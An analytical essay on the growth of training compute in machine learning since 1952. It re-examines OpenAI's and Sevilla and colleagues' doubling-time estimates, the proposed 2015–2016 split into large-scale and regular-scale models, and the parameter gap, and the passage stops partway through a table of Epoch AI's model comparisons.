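OpenAI kept its six examples of important low-compute results, including the Transformer (0.089 petaflop/s-days), out of the trend. AlphaGo Zero appeared four months after the Transformer and used roughly 20,000 times as much compute, though the Transformer has had far more influence on the systems that followed. The other five results date from 2013 and 2014:

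- a translation system that introduced the attention mechanism on which the Transformer builds (0.018 petaflop/s-days)
- generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to spot the fakes (less than 0.006)
- Adam, now a standard method for adjusting parameters (less than 0.0007)
- Word2Vec, which represents words as lists of numbers (less than 0.00045)
- variational autoencoders, another method of generating images (less than 0.0000055)

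Adding all six to the twelve systems above leaves the doubling time at about 3.3 months, using the upper limits where OpenAI gives only a limit. The Transformer pulls down the recent end of the trend line and the other five pull down the early part, so the whole line drops by a factor of about four but doesn't flatten. OpenAI chose these six because they used little compute, so they are no more representative than the original fifteen. They do show that important systems published within a few months of each other could differ in compute by more than four orders of magnitude.

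A small sample is still enough to estimate how far the top of this range moved. If OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero were wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the doubling time between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero would still lie between 3.1 and 3.7 months. But about 25 points, most of them chosen from near the top, can't show whether compute for the systems below grew at the same rate, grew more slowly or formed a separate group.

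## Regressions on many systems: the change of pace around 2010

Sevilla and colleagues fitted log-linear models to 117 systems, 19 from before 2010 and 98 from later, to measure the pace of the whole field, including systems trained with little compute. Training compute doubled every 21.3 months in the earlier period and every 5.6 months in the later one. They also tried 2012 as the boundary.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval | Variation explained (R²) |
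|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 | 16.2–31.3 | 77% |
| 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 | 5.0–6.2 | 70% |
| 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 | 15.6–25.0 | 83% |
| 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 | 4.9–6.7 | 58% |

When the systems are split at 2010, growth in training compute rises from about 1.5x a year before the split to 4.4x after it. The line fitted to the earlier period rises from 3 × 10^4 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP, nearly ten orders of magnitude in 58 years. The line for the later period rises from 10^15 to 6 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly eight orders of magnitude in twelve years. The intervals for the two slopes are far apart, and the difference between the slopes is about ten times its standard error.

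Sevilla and colleagues give the pre-2010 doubling time as 20 months in their abstract and 18 in their conclusion, both inside the interval. In their plain-language summary, they put growth since 2010 at a factor of 10 billion, but the fitted line rises only 60-million-fold. They probably got the larger number by comparing a small system from 2010 with one of the largest from 2021. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives a factor of 55 million, the result of doubling every 5.6 months for twelve years.

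### Could the method have produced the speed-up?

The intervals come from the bootstrap. For the early period, each bootstrap sample is 19 random draws from the 19 systems, with repeats allowed, so it omits about seven systems on average. The early interval is so wide because the slope shifts noticeably when a sample omits several of the oldest or newest systems. Even so, the interval doesn't come close to a 6-month doubling time.

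Sevilla and colleagues removed low-compute outliers, which they defined as models more than two standard deviations below the average for their time. This rule affects the two periods differently. If a model counts as part of its own comparison group, it can't fall that far below the average unless the group has at least six members. Before 2010 a three-year window contained one system on average, so the rule can hardly have removed anything from that period. But the effect on the trend line for the later period is small. If all five excluded models had been three orders of magnitude below the others, putting them back would lower the average compute of the later systems by only about 0.15 orders of magnitude.

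Training compute grew faster among record-setting systems too, and low-compute outliers can't affect that trend. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 19.9 months for the ten records of 1952–2009 (interval 14.4 to 30.4) and 7.2 months for the seven of 2009–2016 (3.1 to 11.9). Seven systems is a very small sample, but these intervals don't overlap either.

### One straight line from 1952 to 2022

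Sevilla and colleagues don't report a single fit to all seventy years, but the end points of their two lines are enough for a rough test. A straight line from 3 × 10^4 FLOP in 1952 to 6 × 10^22 in 2022 rises by 18.3 orders of magnitude, or 0.26 a year. In 2010 it would stand at

log10 C = 4.5 + 58 × 0.26 ≈ 19.6

which is about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The fitted lines put the real level that year between 2 × 10^14 and 10^15, so the single line is about five orders of magnitude too high. In Epoch AI's table of notable models since 2010, the first to use as much as 4 × 10^19 FLOP is the translation system Seq2Seq, in September 2014.

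A least-squares line need not pass through both end points, so this test is a little unfair, but lowering the line doesn't make it fit. The best compromise is about 200 times too high in 2010 and 200 times too low in both 1952 and 2022, and any other straight line misses by more on at least one of those dates. For one growth rate to cover the whole period, the compute estimates for the early systems would have to be wrong by factors of hundreds, all in the same direction.

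### What nineteen systems can decide

The early data average one system every three years. If the systems were spread evenly over the period, the early fit implies a scatter of about one and a half orders of magnitude around the line, equivalent to nine years of growth at the old rate.

This is enough to estimate the average pace to within a factor of two, but not to show that the pace was steady. Each half of the period has only nine or ten systems, so an estimated doubling time of 21 months for either half would have an interval from about one year to six years or more. The pace of growth could have doubled in the 1980s and we couldn't tell from these systems. The height of the line at its recent end is also uncertain by a factor of 20 or 30 in either direction.

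The oldest systems are the hardest to measure. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) begins its chart of training data with Theseus, a robotic mouse that Claude Shannon built in 1950. Theseus learned its way through a maze by bumping into 40 walls and stored the route in relay circuits. Converting that into floating-point operations is largely a matter of convention. A tenfold error in the estimate for one system from the 1950s would change the doubling time by less than a month, but an error shared by all the early estimates would change it more.

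Sevilla and colleagues say that compute before 2010 roughly matched Moore's law, which they define as a doubling of transistor density about every two years. People often simplify this to a doubling of computing performance, which isn't quite the same. Others use a shorter period, such as the 18 months that AI Impacts quoted from OpenAI. The interval of 16 to 31 months for the doubling time before 2010 includes both periods, so training compute may have grown at the same rate as hardware, or somewhat faster or slower. After 2010, it clearly grew faster. A doubling every two years would have multiplied compute by 64 in twelve years, about a millionth of the growth in the fitted line.

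### Later estimates

Researchers have re-estimated the recent trend several times. In a 2024 article, Epoch AI found that training compute had grown 4.1x a year since 2010 (90% interval 3.7x to 4.6x), doubling every 5.9 months. Epoch AI's later fit to 428 models gives 4.7x a year (4.3x to 5.2x), a doubling every 5.4 months, although the headline above it gives 4.4x. These intervals are probably a little too narrow, because the entries aren't all independent. For example, three are versions of the same University of Toronto method, all dated 3 June 2012. The central estimates of the doubling time are still within half a month of the 2022 result.

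The pre-2010 trend has had much less attention. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, says compute doubled roughly every two years from 1950 to 2010 and about every six months afterwards, but it shows no regression for the earlier period. The two-year figure agrees with the 2022 result and OpenAI's 2019 estimate, but this is weak confirmation because the data overlap and the figure is rounded, with no margin of error. The database now has about 200 early models, and refitting the trend to those with compute estimates would be more informative.

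Our World in Data's other figures offer a check on the recent rate. Since 2010, it reports, training datasets have doubled every nine to ten months and parameter counts about every year. Compute for a language model is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so the two growth rates add:

1/9.5 + 1/12 ≈ 0.19 doublings a month

That is one doubling every 5.3 months. The formula doesn't hold exactly for other kinds of model. Many compute estimates were also calculated from parameter and data counts, so the agreement shows consistency more than independent support.

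### 2010 or 2012

Most histories begin the deep learning era with AlexNet, in September 2012. Sevilla and colleagues argue that 2010 fits the evidence best, although in the main text of their summary they put the start between 2010 and 2012. The recent doubling time is 5.6 months with one start date and 5.7 months with the other. They present this as a sign of robustness, which is true of the growth rate, but it also means that the regressions give no reason to prefer either date.

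The argument for 2010 therefore comes from the history of the techniques. AlexNet was a large network that ran on GPUs and beat the traditional methods, and Sevilla and colleagues found precedents for each of these features:

- **GPUs.** Steinkraus and two colleagues explained in 2005 how useful GPUs could be for machine learning. In 2006 another group used them to train convolutional networks, the type of image network to which AlexNet belongs, and in 2009 Raina and colleagues trained a network with 100 million parameters on them.
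- **Depth.** Cireşan and colleagues built networks with up to nine hidden layers (layers between input and output) in work published from 2010 onwards. By the same count AlexNet had eight.
- **Results.** Cireşan's networks substantially improved on the best results for handwritten digits in 2010 and 2011. A 2010 language model by Mikolov and colleagues surpassed all its competitors on a test that used text from the *Wall Street Journal*.

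Speech recognition changed over the same period. Deng, Yu and Hinton ran a workshop on deep learning for speech in 2009, and by 2012 four leading speech laboratories had jointly published their view that deep learning would bring major advances.

These examples show that AlexNet's ingredients existed earlier, but they are weaker evidence of what most researchers were doing. Sevilla and colleagues say that training large models on GPUs was already common by 2010, while OpenAI describes it as uncommon before 2012, and a few pioneering papers can't settle the disagreement. The era would begin in 2005 or 2006 if dated from the first use of GPUs, but even 2012 could easily be too early if it is dated from their general adoption.

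Training compute data give some support to dating the change of pace before AlexNet. The table below compares the earliest systems from 2010 onward in Epoch AI's data with the 1952–2009 trend, extended to the middle of each year.

| Year | Systems | Median (FLOP) | Highest (FLOP) | Old trend extended (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 5.4 × 10^16 | 2.4 × 10^14 |
| 2011 | 5 | 2.6 × 10^16 | 5.2 × 10^16 | 3.6 × 10^14 |
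| 2012 | 8 | 2.9 × 10^17 | 6.0 × 10^17 | 5.3 × 10^14 |
| 2013 | 10 | 7 × 10^16 | 2.6 × 10^18 | 7.8 × 10^14 |
| 2014 | 14 | 9 × 10^17 | 3.0 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^15 |

The median for 2010 is only five times the old trend, well within the trend's uncertainty. By 2011, a year before AlexNet, it is about 70 times the old trend. AlexNet used 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, less than the 6.0 × 10^17 used by a Google system that learned to recognise objects in unlabelled images in July 2012. The medians are erratic because there are so few systems a year, as the fall in 2013 shows, but they show no distinct change at AlexNet's appearance in September 2012.

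Epoch AI's table starts in 2010, so it can't show whether the change began earlier. The two lines in the 2022 paper suggest that it might have. Extended backwards, the later line meets the earlier one in about 2008, give or take roughly three years. The regressions are therefore compatible with any date from about 2005 to 2012, and 2010 is a reasonable convention within that range.

### A sharp bend or a gradual one

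Sevilla and colleagues saw no noticeable jump between the two periods. Their later line starts five times higher than the earlier one ends, but that gap is small compared with the uncertainty of the early line. Their estimates could also understate the gap. They mention in their summary that they often assumed GPUs ran at 10% of peak speed. If the real figure was 30%, those estimates are three times too low, but even a fifteenfold gap would prove little.

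Growth might also have accelerated smoothly over the whole seventy years, with no boundary. Epoch AI raised this possibility in 2024 because growth differed so much before and after 2010, but left it for future work. The fitted levels allow a rough check of two such curves. Both must pass through 3 × 10^4 FLOP in 1952, about 4.5 × 10^14 in 2010 (midway between the two lines on a logarithmic scale) and 6 × 10^22 in 2022.

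In the simplest version, the slope rises by the same amount every year. To reach all three levels, this curve has to start with compute falling about a hundredfold between 1952 and 1969. That is hard to believe, because computers improved quickly in those years.

Hyperbolic growth is more plausible because it stays slow for longer and then accelerates harder. The hyperbolic curve through the same levels has a slope, in orders of magnitude a year, of

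b = 6.9 / (2027.4 − year)

This curve gives a doubling time of 39 months in 1952, 9 months in 2010 and less than 3 months in 2022, with compute becoming infinite in 2027. It predicts an average doubling time of about 4.2 months over 2016–2022. Sevilla and colleagues measured 6.7 months for those years (interval 4.9 to 10.0), after 5.3 months for 2010–2016. So growth doesn't seem to have kept accelerating after 2010 as the curve predicts.

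The three levels come from straight-line fits, so the check can only rule out curves that miss them by a lot. It suggests that most of the acceleration happened within a limited period around 2010. The data cannshow whether that took one year or ten, because with this much scatter, a bend spread over several years would look much like a sharp one.

### Trends by field

Average training compute can rise without growth in any field if researchers move from fields that use little compute to fields that use more. Sevilla and colleagues' separate fits by field for 2009–2022 let us check whether this happened.

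| Field | Systems | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 | 5.1 to 7.4 |
| Language | 36 | 4.8 | 4.1 to 6.2 |
| Games | 13 | 4.5 | −4.1 to 35.5 |
| Other | 19 | 6.8 | 5.8 to 8.2 |

Vision and language both grew at about the overall rate, so a shift between fields can't explain most of the trend. Language appears to have grown faster, but the intervals overlap. "Other" combines speech, robotics, driving and several more fields with fewer than ten systems each.

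These fits are less informative about the change around 2010. Judging by its slope and end points, the language line begins only in about 2013 or 2014, so vision is the only large field with a trend reaching back to about 2010. Nineteen early systems are too few to divide by field, so this dataset can't show whether vision and language sped up at the same time.

The games result is hardly a trend. A negative doubling time means that compute fell in some of the bootstrap samples. The interval for the slope runs from 0.0 to 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, or from no growth in compute to more than tenfold growth. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that the data may be too sparse, that different games may be different fields, or that researchers haven't pushed forward in games as systematically as elsewhere. They also note that the group mixes very large corporate projects with much more modest work.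 Compute could differ enormously even between one developer's projects. In Epoch AI's data, DeepMind's AlphaStar used 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2019, and three weeks later its MuZero, which learned board games and Atari games, used 4.8 × 10^19, less than a two-thousandth as much.

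## The proposed split of 2015-2016: large-scale and regular-scale models

A single trend line fits the training compute of notable systems from 2010 to 2015 reasonably well. Sevilla and colleagues argued that a second, higher trend began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In their account, large companies then trained a series of systems with far more compute than the rest of the field used. They called these systems large-scale and all others regular-scale.

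| Period | Group | Systems | Fitted line, start to end (FLOP) | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2016 | All | 20 | 6 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^18 | 5.3 | 3.9–8.5 | 55% |
| 2016–2022 | All | 79 | 10^19 to 5 × 10^22 | 6.7 | 4.9–10.0 | 33% |
| 2016–2022 | Regular-scale | 60 | 3 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^22 | 5.9 | 4.4–7.9 | 48% |
| 2016–2022 | Large-scale | 19 | 4 × 10^21 to 6 × 10^23 | 10.7 | 7.9–25.6 | 66% |

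Other tables in the paper give large-scale doubling times of 9.9 and 10.3 months, for slightly different samples.

The paper gives the gap between the two groups as a factor of 10 to 100 in the abstract, two orders of magnitude in the main text, and two to three orders of magnitude in the conclusion. These figures differ partly because the gap narrows over time. The large-scale trend line starts about 1,300 times higher than the regular-scale line (3.1 orders of magnitude) and ends only 30 times higher (1.5), with an average gap of 2.3 orders of magnitude.

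The large-scale group also seems to grow more slowly, but the evidence is thin. The intervals for the two groups' doubling times meet at 7.9 months, and Sevilla and colleagues thought that noise might explain the difference. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* used the same category and also found slower growth in spending, with costs rising by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year for large-scale systems, compared with 0.49 for all systems.

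### How the sorting worked

Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale systems by eye. They then looked for a numerical rule that would select roughly the same ones. The rule uses a Z-score, which compares a system with others published at about the same time:

Z = (log10 C − average of neighbours) / standard deviation of neighbours

C is the system's training compute, and the average and standard deviation are also on the logarithmic scale. A system counts as large-scale if its Z is at least 0.76. For example, if its neighbours average 10^19 FLOP with a standard deviation of 1.4 orders of magnitude, the threshold is 19 + 0.76 × 1.4 ≈ 20.1 on the logarithmic scale, or about 12 times the average.

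The paper's table of definitions counts systems within two years as neighbours, but its description of the method gives a year and a half.

A more serious problem is that they applied the rule only to years after the proposed split. Some systems always use far more compute than average, so the rule would probably have produced a "large-scale" group in earlier years too. It selects four of the 14 systems that Epoch AI's current table of notable models lists for 2014: the translation system Seq2Seq, the language model SNM-skip, and two versions of VGG, an image network from the University of Oxford. SNM-skip used 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP in December 2014, close to the 3.8 × 10^20 used ten months later by the first AlphaGo, which supposedly opened the new era.

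When Sevilla and colleagues announced their paper on the forum LessWrong, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a collective that trains openly available language models, questioned the large-scale category. She thought they seemed to have taken a few of the most expensive models of each year and given them a different label. She asked why the group left out large language models such as Microsoft's Turing-NLG and Google's GShard and Switch, and suspected that a slightly different sample of papers could lead to very different conclusions.

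Jaime Sevilla replied that suspicion was reasonable and that the selection was "half intuition and half convenience". But he stood by the distinction because he thought companies had abruptly raised their budgets for some flagship models around 2016. He also listed 13 systems that could reasonably go on either side of the line, which is a lot for a group of about 20. The 13 include Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2.

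### Moving the threshold

After this exchange, Sevilla and colleagues added an analysis with two lower thresholds to the paper. It covers 83 systems from 2016 to 2022.

| Threshold | Large-scale systems | Doubling time, large-scale (months) | 95% interval | Doubling time, regular-scale (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 | 7.6–21.9 | 6.0 |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 | 7.8–19.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 | 8.3–22.1 | 6.7 |

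The doubling times barely change with the threshold, even though the lowest threshold makes the large-scale group 60% bigger. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that the findings were at least somewhat robust, but called the exact threshold debatable.

The growth rates don't depend much on the cutoff between large-scale and regular-scale models, but that doesn't show that there are two groups, because splitting a single group by size would also give two steadily rising trends, wherever the cutoff was.

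### Cutting one bell curve in two

The following calculation, which is not in the paper, estimates how much of the published pattern the sorting alone could produce. It assumes a single group of systems whose compute grows at a steady rate, with individual systems scattered around the trend in a bell curve of constant width (a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale).

If the systems followed a bell curve, 22% would lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average. In the paper, 20 of 83 systems (24%) lie above this cut. Their average Z is +1.34, compared with −0.38 for the systems below it, a difference of 1.7 standard deviations.

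The fit for all 79 systems shows how large a standard deviation is. Its slope is 0.54 orders of magnitude a year, and if publication dates are spread evenly over six years, their standard deviation is about 1.75 years. The trend explains 33% of the variation, which leaves 67% as scatter:

scatter = 0.54 × 1.75 × √(0.67 / 0.33) ≈ 1.35 orders of magnitude

The expected distance between the two lines is therefore 1.7 × 1.35, or about 2.3 orders of magnitude. This is the same as the average distance between the published lines.

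| | One bell curve, cut at 0.76 | Published fits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of systems above the cut | 22% | 24% |
| Average distance between the lines (OOM) | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| R², lower group | about 50% | 48% |
| R², upper group | about 70% | 66% |

The better fit of the separate lines is not evidence for a split either, because sorting systems by compute removes much of the scatter within each group. Two lines will therefore fit better than one even when the division is arbitrary. Moving the threshold to 0.54 would reduce the expected distance by less than 0.1 orders of magnitude, so the choice of threshold matters little.

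However, a single bell curve of constant width should produce parallel lines, and the published lines converge. The gap between them shrinks by about 0.27 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, the remaining gap of 1.5 orders of magnitude would close in five and a half years, in the second half of 2027. The systems in the upper group are also less scattered than expected, varying by about 0.45 orders of magnitude around their line, compared with about 0.65 for the top of a bell curve.

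Neither discrepancy is strong evidence for two groups. The difference between the two slopes is only a little more than twice its standard error, and a few very large systems near the start could produce it. A limit on what anyone could afford would also make the top of a single group more tightly bunched than a bell curve would be. The lines can't actually cross while the rule applies, because it defines large-scale systems as those well above their neighbours, so at least one of the two growth rates had to change.

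Later data suggest that the slower rate did not last. In 2024, Epoch AI applied the old threshold to its larger dataset and found that the training compute of large-scale models had grown by 3.7x a year from 2010 to May 2024 (90% interval 3.4x to 4.0x), compared with the 2022 estimate of 2.3x. The two estimates cover different periods, so the comparison isn't exact, but 3.7x is close to the 4.1x that Epoch AI found for notable models in general. Epoch AI has since replaced the category with a simpler one, the ten largest models at any time, partly because it is less sensitive to outliers.

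The number of systems near the threshold is also evidence against a split. Lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.54 adds 12 systems to the large-scale group. A single bell curve would put about six systems in that band. Two separate groups, with the distance and scatter of the published fits, would put only about four there, because the band lies in the dip between them. Sevilla and colleagues may have chosen 0.54 to include particular systems, which would inflate the count, but the band still holds more systems than a split would predict.

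### The case for a real split

The trend in the rest of the field continues unchanged through 2016. The line for all systems of 2010–2016 ends at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and the regular-scale line starts there and rises at nearly the same rate. Sevilla and colleagues saw this as support for treating the large-scale trend as separate.

The continuity between the earlier line and the regular-scale line is a better argument for the split than the stable thresholds. If the field were still one group, removing its top quarter would lower the average of the remainder, and the regular-scale line should start about half an order of magnitude below the end of the earlier line. The published lines show no such step. But the earlier line is based on only 20 systems, and the standard error of its level in 2016 is also about half an order of magnitude, so the missing step could easily be due to chance.

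Their other main argument is that from 2016 companies were willing to spend far more on some projects than past trends would have predicted. One outside estimate put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million. If companies paid for these systems from a different kind of budget, for publicity or expected profit, there would be a reason besides compute to treat them as a separate group. AlphaGo, for example, had a documentary made about it, and OpenAI sold access to GPT-3. But Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that without inside knowledge they could hardly tell whether these projects were different in kind or continued an existing trend.

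Company funding alone doesn't separate large-scale models from regular-scale ones, because the same companies also trained small systems. In Epoch AI's table, Google's 2017 papers include the Transformer, at 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, and an image-recognition system called JFT, at 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP. Anyone defending the split on the basis of budgets would have to show which projects were flagships without looking at how much compute they used.

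The compute estimates for the first large-scale systems have also changed. OpenAI's 2018 chart put AlphaGo Zero at roughly 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/250 of OpenAI's figure. It lists AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20 and AlphaZero at 1.1 × 10^20. The notes to Epoch AI's table give no reason for the change, but the new figures may leave out the simulated games, which took most of the compute.

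The distribution of training compute in 2016 and 2017 depends heavily on which estimate is used for AlphaGo Zero. Google's neural translation system, GNMT, is the largest of the 35 systems in Epoch AI's table for those years. AlphaGo Zero used 26 times as much compute as GNMT by OpenAI's estimate, but only a tenth as much by the new one. When the systems are ranked by the new estimates, each system in the upper half of the table used at most about three times as much compute as the next one down. The widest gap in the table is a factor of 4.6, near the bottom, between 2.1 × 10^16 and 9.7 × 10^16 FLOP.

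If the new estimates are right, there was no visible gap when the second trend supposedly began. Under the old estimates, there was a gap in 2017, but it depends mainly on one laboratory's board-game programs.

### Reconciling the fast and slow estimates

A split would explain why two earlier studies, which both assumed a single trend, disagreed so much. OpenAI estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months for the years up to 2017. For 2018 to 2020, Sevilla and colleagues took a doubling time of more than two years from Lyzhov's analysis.

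An example with invented numbers shows the effect of mixing two groups. Suppose training compute in both groups grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year (doubling every six months), and one group always stays two orders of magnitude above the other. A sample that starts in the lower group and ends in the upper one five years later rises by 5 × 0.6 + 2 = 5 orders of magnitude, or one a year. This is a doubling every 3.6 months, although neither group grew that fast. Once the sample consists only of upper-group systems, growth appears to slow sharply.

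To test this explanation, Sevilla and colleagues divided their data at AlphaZero, the last system on OpenAI's chart.

| Group | Doubling time to December 2017 (months) | 95% interval | Doubling time from December 2017 (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 | 2.8–6.2 | 4.5 | 3.3–7.1 |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 | 3.2–7.8 | 4.2 | 3.1–6.0 |
| Large-scale | 3.0 | 2.1–3.5 | 8.7 | 5.4–14.6 |

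The earlier period starts with AlexNet in September 2012, except for the large-scale group, which starts with AlphaGo in September 2015 and has only seven systems. The later period runs to February 2022.

Mixing large-scale and regular-scale systems accounts for only about half of the excess growth in the earlier period. Removing the large-scale systems lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 to 4.5 months, which is still shorter than the long-run value of 5.7 months. There may be little excess growth to explain, however, because the interval for all systems in that period, 2.8 to 6.2 months, includes 5.7.

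The large-scale systems still show the pattern of fast growth followed by slow growth that the split was meant to replace. Their training compute doubles every 3.0 months up to the end of 2017 and every 8.7 months afterwards, and the uncertainty intervals are far apart. AlphaGo Zero's position far above later systems would explain this slowdown without a second trend.

For all systems, the fitted doubling time is 3.7 months in the earlier period and 4.5 months in the later one, but 5.7 months over both together. The combined growth rate is slower because the fitted lines drop twentyfold between the periods, in December 2017, from 10^21 FLOP at the end of the earlier line to 5 × 10^19 at the start of the later one. Actual training compute did not fall this way. The earlier period ends with a cluster of very large DeepMind systems, which probably makes its line steeper, so both short-period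 rates are poor guides to the underlying pace.

Sevilla and colleagues also considered a reading with no split, in which a single trend doubled about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months afterwards. OpenAI's estimate would then differ from the long-run one because it covers a period of faster growth. They thought either explanation could account for the difference, but preferred the split because of the departure in funding and their impression that the large-scale trend predicted developments after 2017 better than a single trend did.

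The claim about prediction is weak. About two-thirds of the large-scale systems date from after 2017, so the line passes close to those later systems because they determined its slope. A forecaster at the end of 2017 would have had only the seven earlier systems, which give a doubling time of 3.0 months. Extending that trend to February 2022 gives about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, tens of thousands of times more than large-scale systems used at the time.

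Sevilla defended the split more modestly in his reply to Biderman. He called a fast trend that slowed after 2017 "not an entirely unreasonable interpretation", but thought it explained the sudden jumps around 2016 less well. He and his coauthors also say in the paper's conclusion that they are not confident in the distinction between the two groups.

### A gap in model size

Model sizes are better evidence for two groups. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) reports the parameter counts of 238 notable systems. Among language models from 2020 onwards, it found many with fewer than 20 billion parameters and many with more than 70 billion, but hardly any in between. Derek Jones first noticed this gap in 2021.

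The researchers tested whether chance could have produced the gap in model sizes. They fitted a single straight line to the logarithm of model size, with normally distributed scatter around it. From this fit, they generated 238 artificial sizes at the real publication dates and measured the widest empty interval with at least ten models on each side. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times and estimated the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at about 1 in 100,000. That estimate must involve some extrapolation, since 10,000 runs are too few to measure such a small probability directly.

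This is a much better test than changing a Z-score threshold, because it looks for empty space and accounts for the possibility of a gap at any size. Its weakness is that it assumes growth follows a single straight line. In the real data, growth sped up from 0.1 orders of magnitude per year before 2018 to 0.9 afterwards, so recent models cover a range of sizes that the simulation rarely reaches. Wide gaps are more likely where models are thinly spread, so the tiny probability may be evidence against steady growth more than for two groups.

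The result is also weaker within individual fields. Only language models and a mixed category called "Other" had systems above the gap. The probability was 2% for the 71 language models alone and 23% for the mixed category, and the second figure is too high to count as evidence. Villalobos and colleagues warned that dividing so few systems by both date and size risked overfitting, or mistaking chance features of the sample for a pattern.

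Even if the gap in model size was real, it doesn't match the proposed split in compute. It is a factor of 3.5 (0.54 orders of magnitude) rather than two or three orders of magnitude, and it opened in 2020 with GPT-3, five years after AlphaGo. Villalobos and colleagues expected a proportional gap in training compute but found only a small one, and only among language models. When they plotted compute against size for language models released after GPT-3, they saw two clusters, one using less compute and one using more. Overall, model size began growing faster in about 2018, three years after a similar change in compute. They thought this delay might reflect rising interest in language models, which have many parameters for the compute they use.

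The gap also narrowed quickly, from one order of magnitude to 0.91 with Google's FLAN in 2021, then to 0.61 with DeepMind's Chinchilla and 0.54 with EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022. It was never quite empty, because the dataset excluded some models of intermediate size. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model didn't meet the inclusion criteria, and the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM was left out because the dataset kept only the largest model from each paper. Villalobos and colleagues expected the gap to close within a couple of years, and Epoch AI's table for 2023 includes LLaMA-65B, Falcon-40B and Yi-34B, whose names give their sizes in billions of parameters.

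Villalobos and colleagues found competition for records the most convincing explanation for the gap. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model and showed that size improved results, so anyone who wanted to beat it had to build a model at least as large or find a new method, while everyone else worked on other problems. Most of the 14 models they list above the gap were notable for setting records in text generation. The models below it had more varied aims, such as Arabic text, Japanese dialogue or more efficient designs. The two groups therefore differ in purpose as well as size, though Villalobos and colleagues judged each model's purpose from a quick look at the abstract. Word2Vec is also a counterexample to their explanation, because it made a similar jump in 2013 without leaving a gap behind it.

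An engineering threshold may have contributed. A single machine with 8 or 16 GPUs could train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Anything larger had to run across several machines, which required a lot of extra programming. Once a team had done that work, it had little reason to stop at 30 billion. But the practitioners whom Villalobos and colleagues contacted did not mention this as a major factor.

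Google, Microsoft and DeepMind all released models above and below the gap, but none in it. Differences in resources between developers wouldn't explain this, which weakens the idea that corporate money by itself created a separate class of models.

### A test for two peaks

The direct way to look for a split in compute is to subtract the fitted trend from the logarithm of each system's compute and plot a histogram of the differences. A single group would produce one peak, while two groups would produce two peaks with a dip between them if they were far enough apart. A formal version would compare the fit of one bell curve with that of two, penalising the second model for its extra parameters.

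The test has to cover the years before 2015 as well as those after, because the claim is that something changed. If it did, the distribution should have one peak in 2010–2015 and two in the following years. Two peaks in both periods would mean that the field had always had a class of systems trained with unusually large amounts of compute, while one peak in both would mean that the large-scale group was just the top of an ordinary spread. The trend line for each period must also be fitted to all the systems together, because fitting separate lines to systems already sorted by compute would assume the split that the test is meant to detect.

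The 2022 dataset was probably too small to show a dip between the two groups. If the groups existed with the sizes, distance and scatter of the published fits, a band half an order of magnitude wide would contain about ten of the 83 systems at the upper peak and about six at the bottom of the dip. Chance often produces a difference of four. Epoch AI's table has 428 systems, most of them published after 2015, so the same dip would be much easier to see. The early years are harder to test because there are fewer than 60 systems from 2010 to 2015. The revised AlphaGo estimates also need an explanation before anyone runs the test, since those systems are supposed to mark the start of the upper group.

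## One curve or several: formal comparisons

A new era could appear in the data as a split into two groups, a change in growth rate or a jump in level. In its 2024 article, Epoch AI tested for the last two. It fitted and scored four curves on the same systems: a simple exponential, a kinked exponential, a discontinuity (a jump, with or without a new growth rate) and hyperbolic growth. For notable models since 2010, the simple exponential scored best, by a small margin. For the largest models, it scored clearly worse than both curves with a break, and the break was a slowdown around 2018.

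### How the scoring works

Extra parameters can always make a curve fit better, even when they only fit noise, so a fair comparison has to charge for them. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) does this:

BIC = n × ln(average squared error) + k × ln n + constant

Here n is the number of systems, k is the number of parameters, and the errors are in orders of magnitude. A lower score is better. The constant is the same for every curve fitted to the same systems, so only differences between scores matter. With Epoch AI's 333 notable models, each extra parameter adds ln 333, or about 5.8 points, to the score, so it improves the score only if it reduces the average squared error by at least 1.7%. A difference of 6 points corresponds to odds of roughly 20 to 1.

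A simple exponential has two parameters, its height and its slope. Hyperbolic growth needs one more, the date at which compute would become infinite. A kink needs two more than the exponential (a break date and a second slope), and a discontinuity needs three (those two and the size of the jump). But Epoch AI's published scores and p-values agree with each other only if it counted three extra parameters for the kink and four for the discontinuity. This stricter count is defensible because a curve whose break can fall anywhere can fit more noise than one with an ordinary extra parameter.

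Epoch AI searched for the break date with the lowest BIC, leaving at least ten systems on each side. For ten-fold cross-validation, it split the systems into ten parts and measured each curve's error on every part after fitting it to the other nine. It also drew 1,000 bootstrap samples, refitted all the curves to each and counted how often a more complex curve had a lower BIC than the simple one.

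### Notable models: no clear break since 2010

| Curve | BIC | Cross-validated squared error | Beats simple exponential in bootstrap | Chi-squared p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | 1351.9 | 3.27 | – | – |
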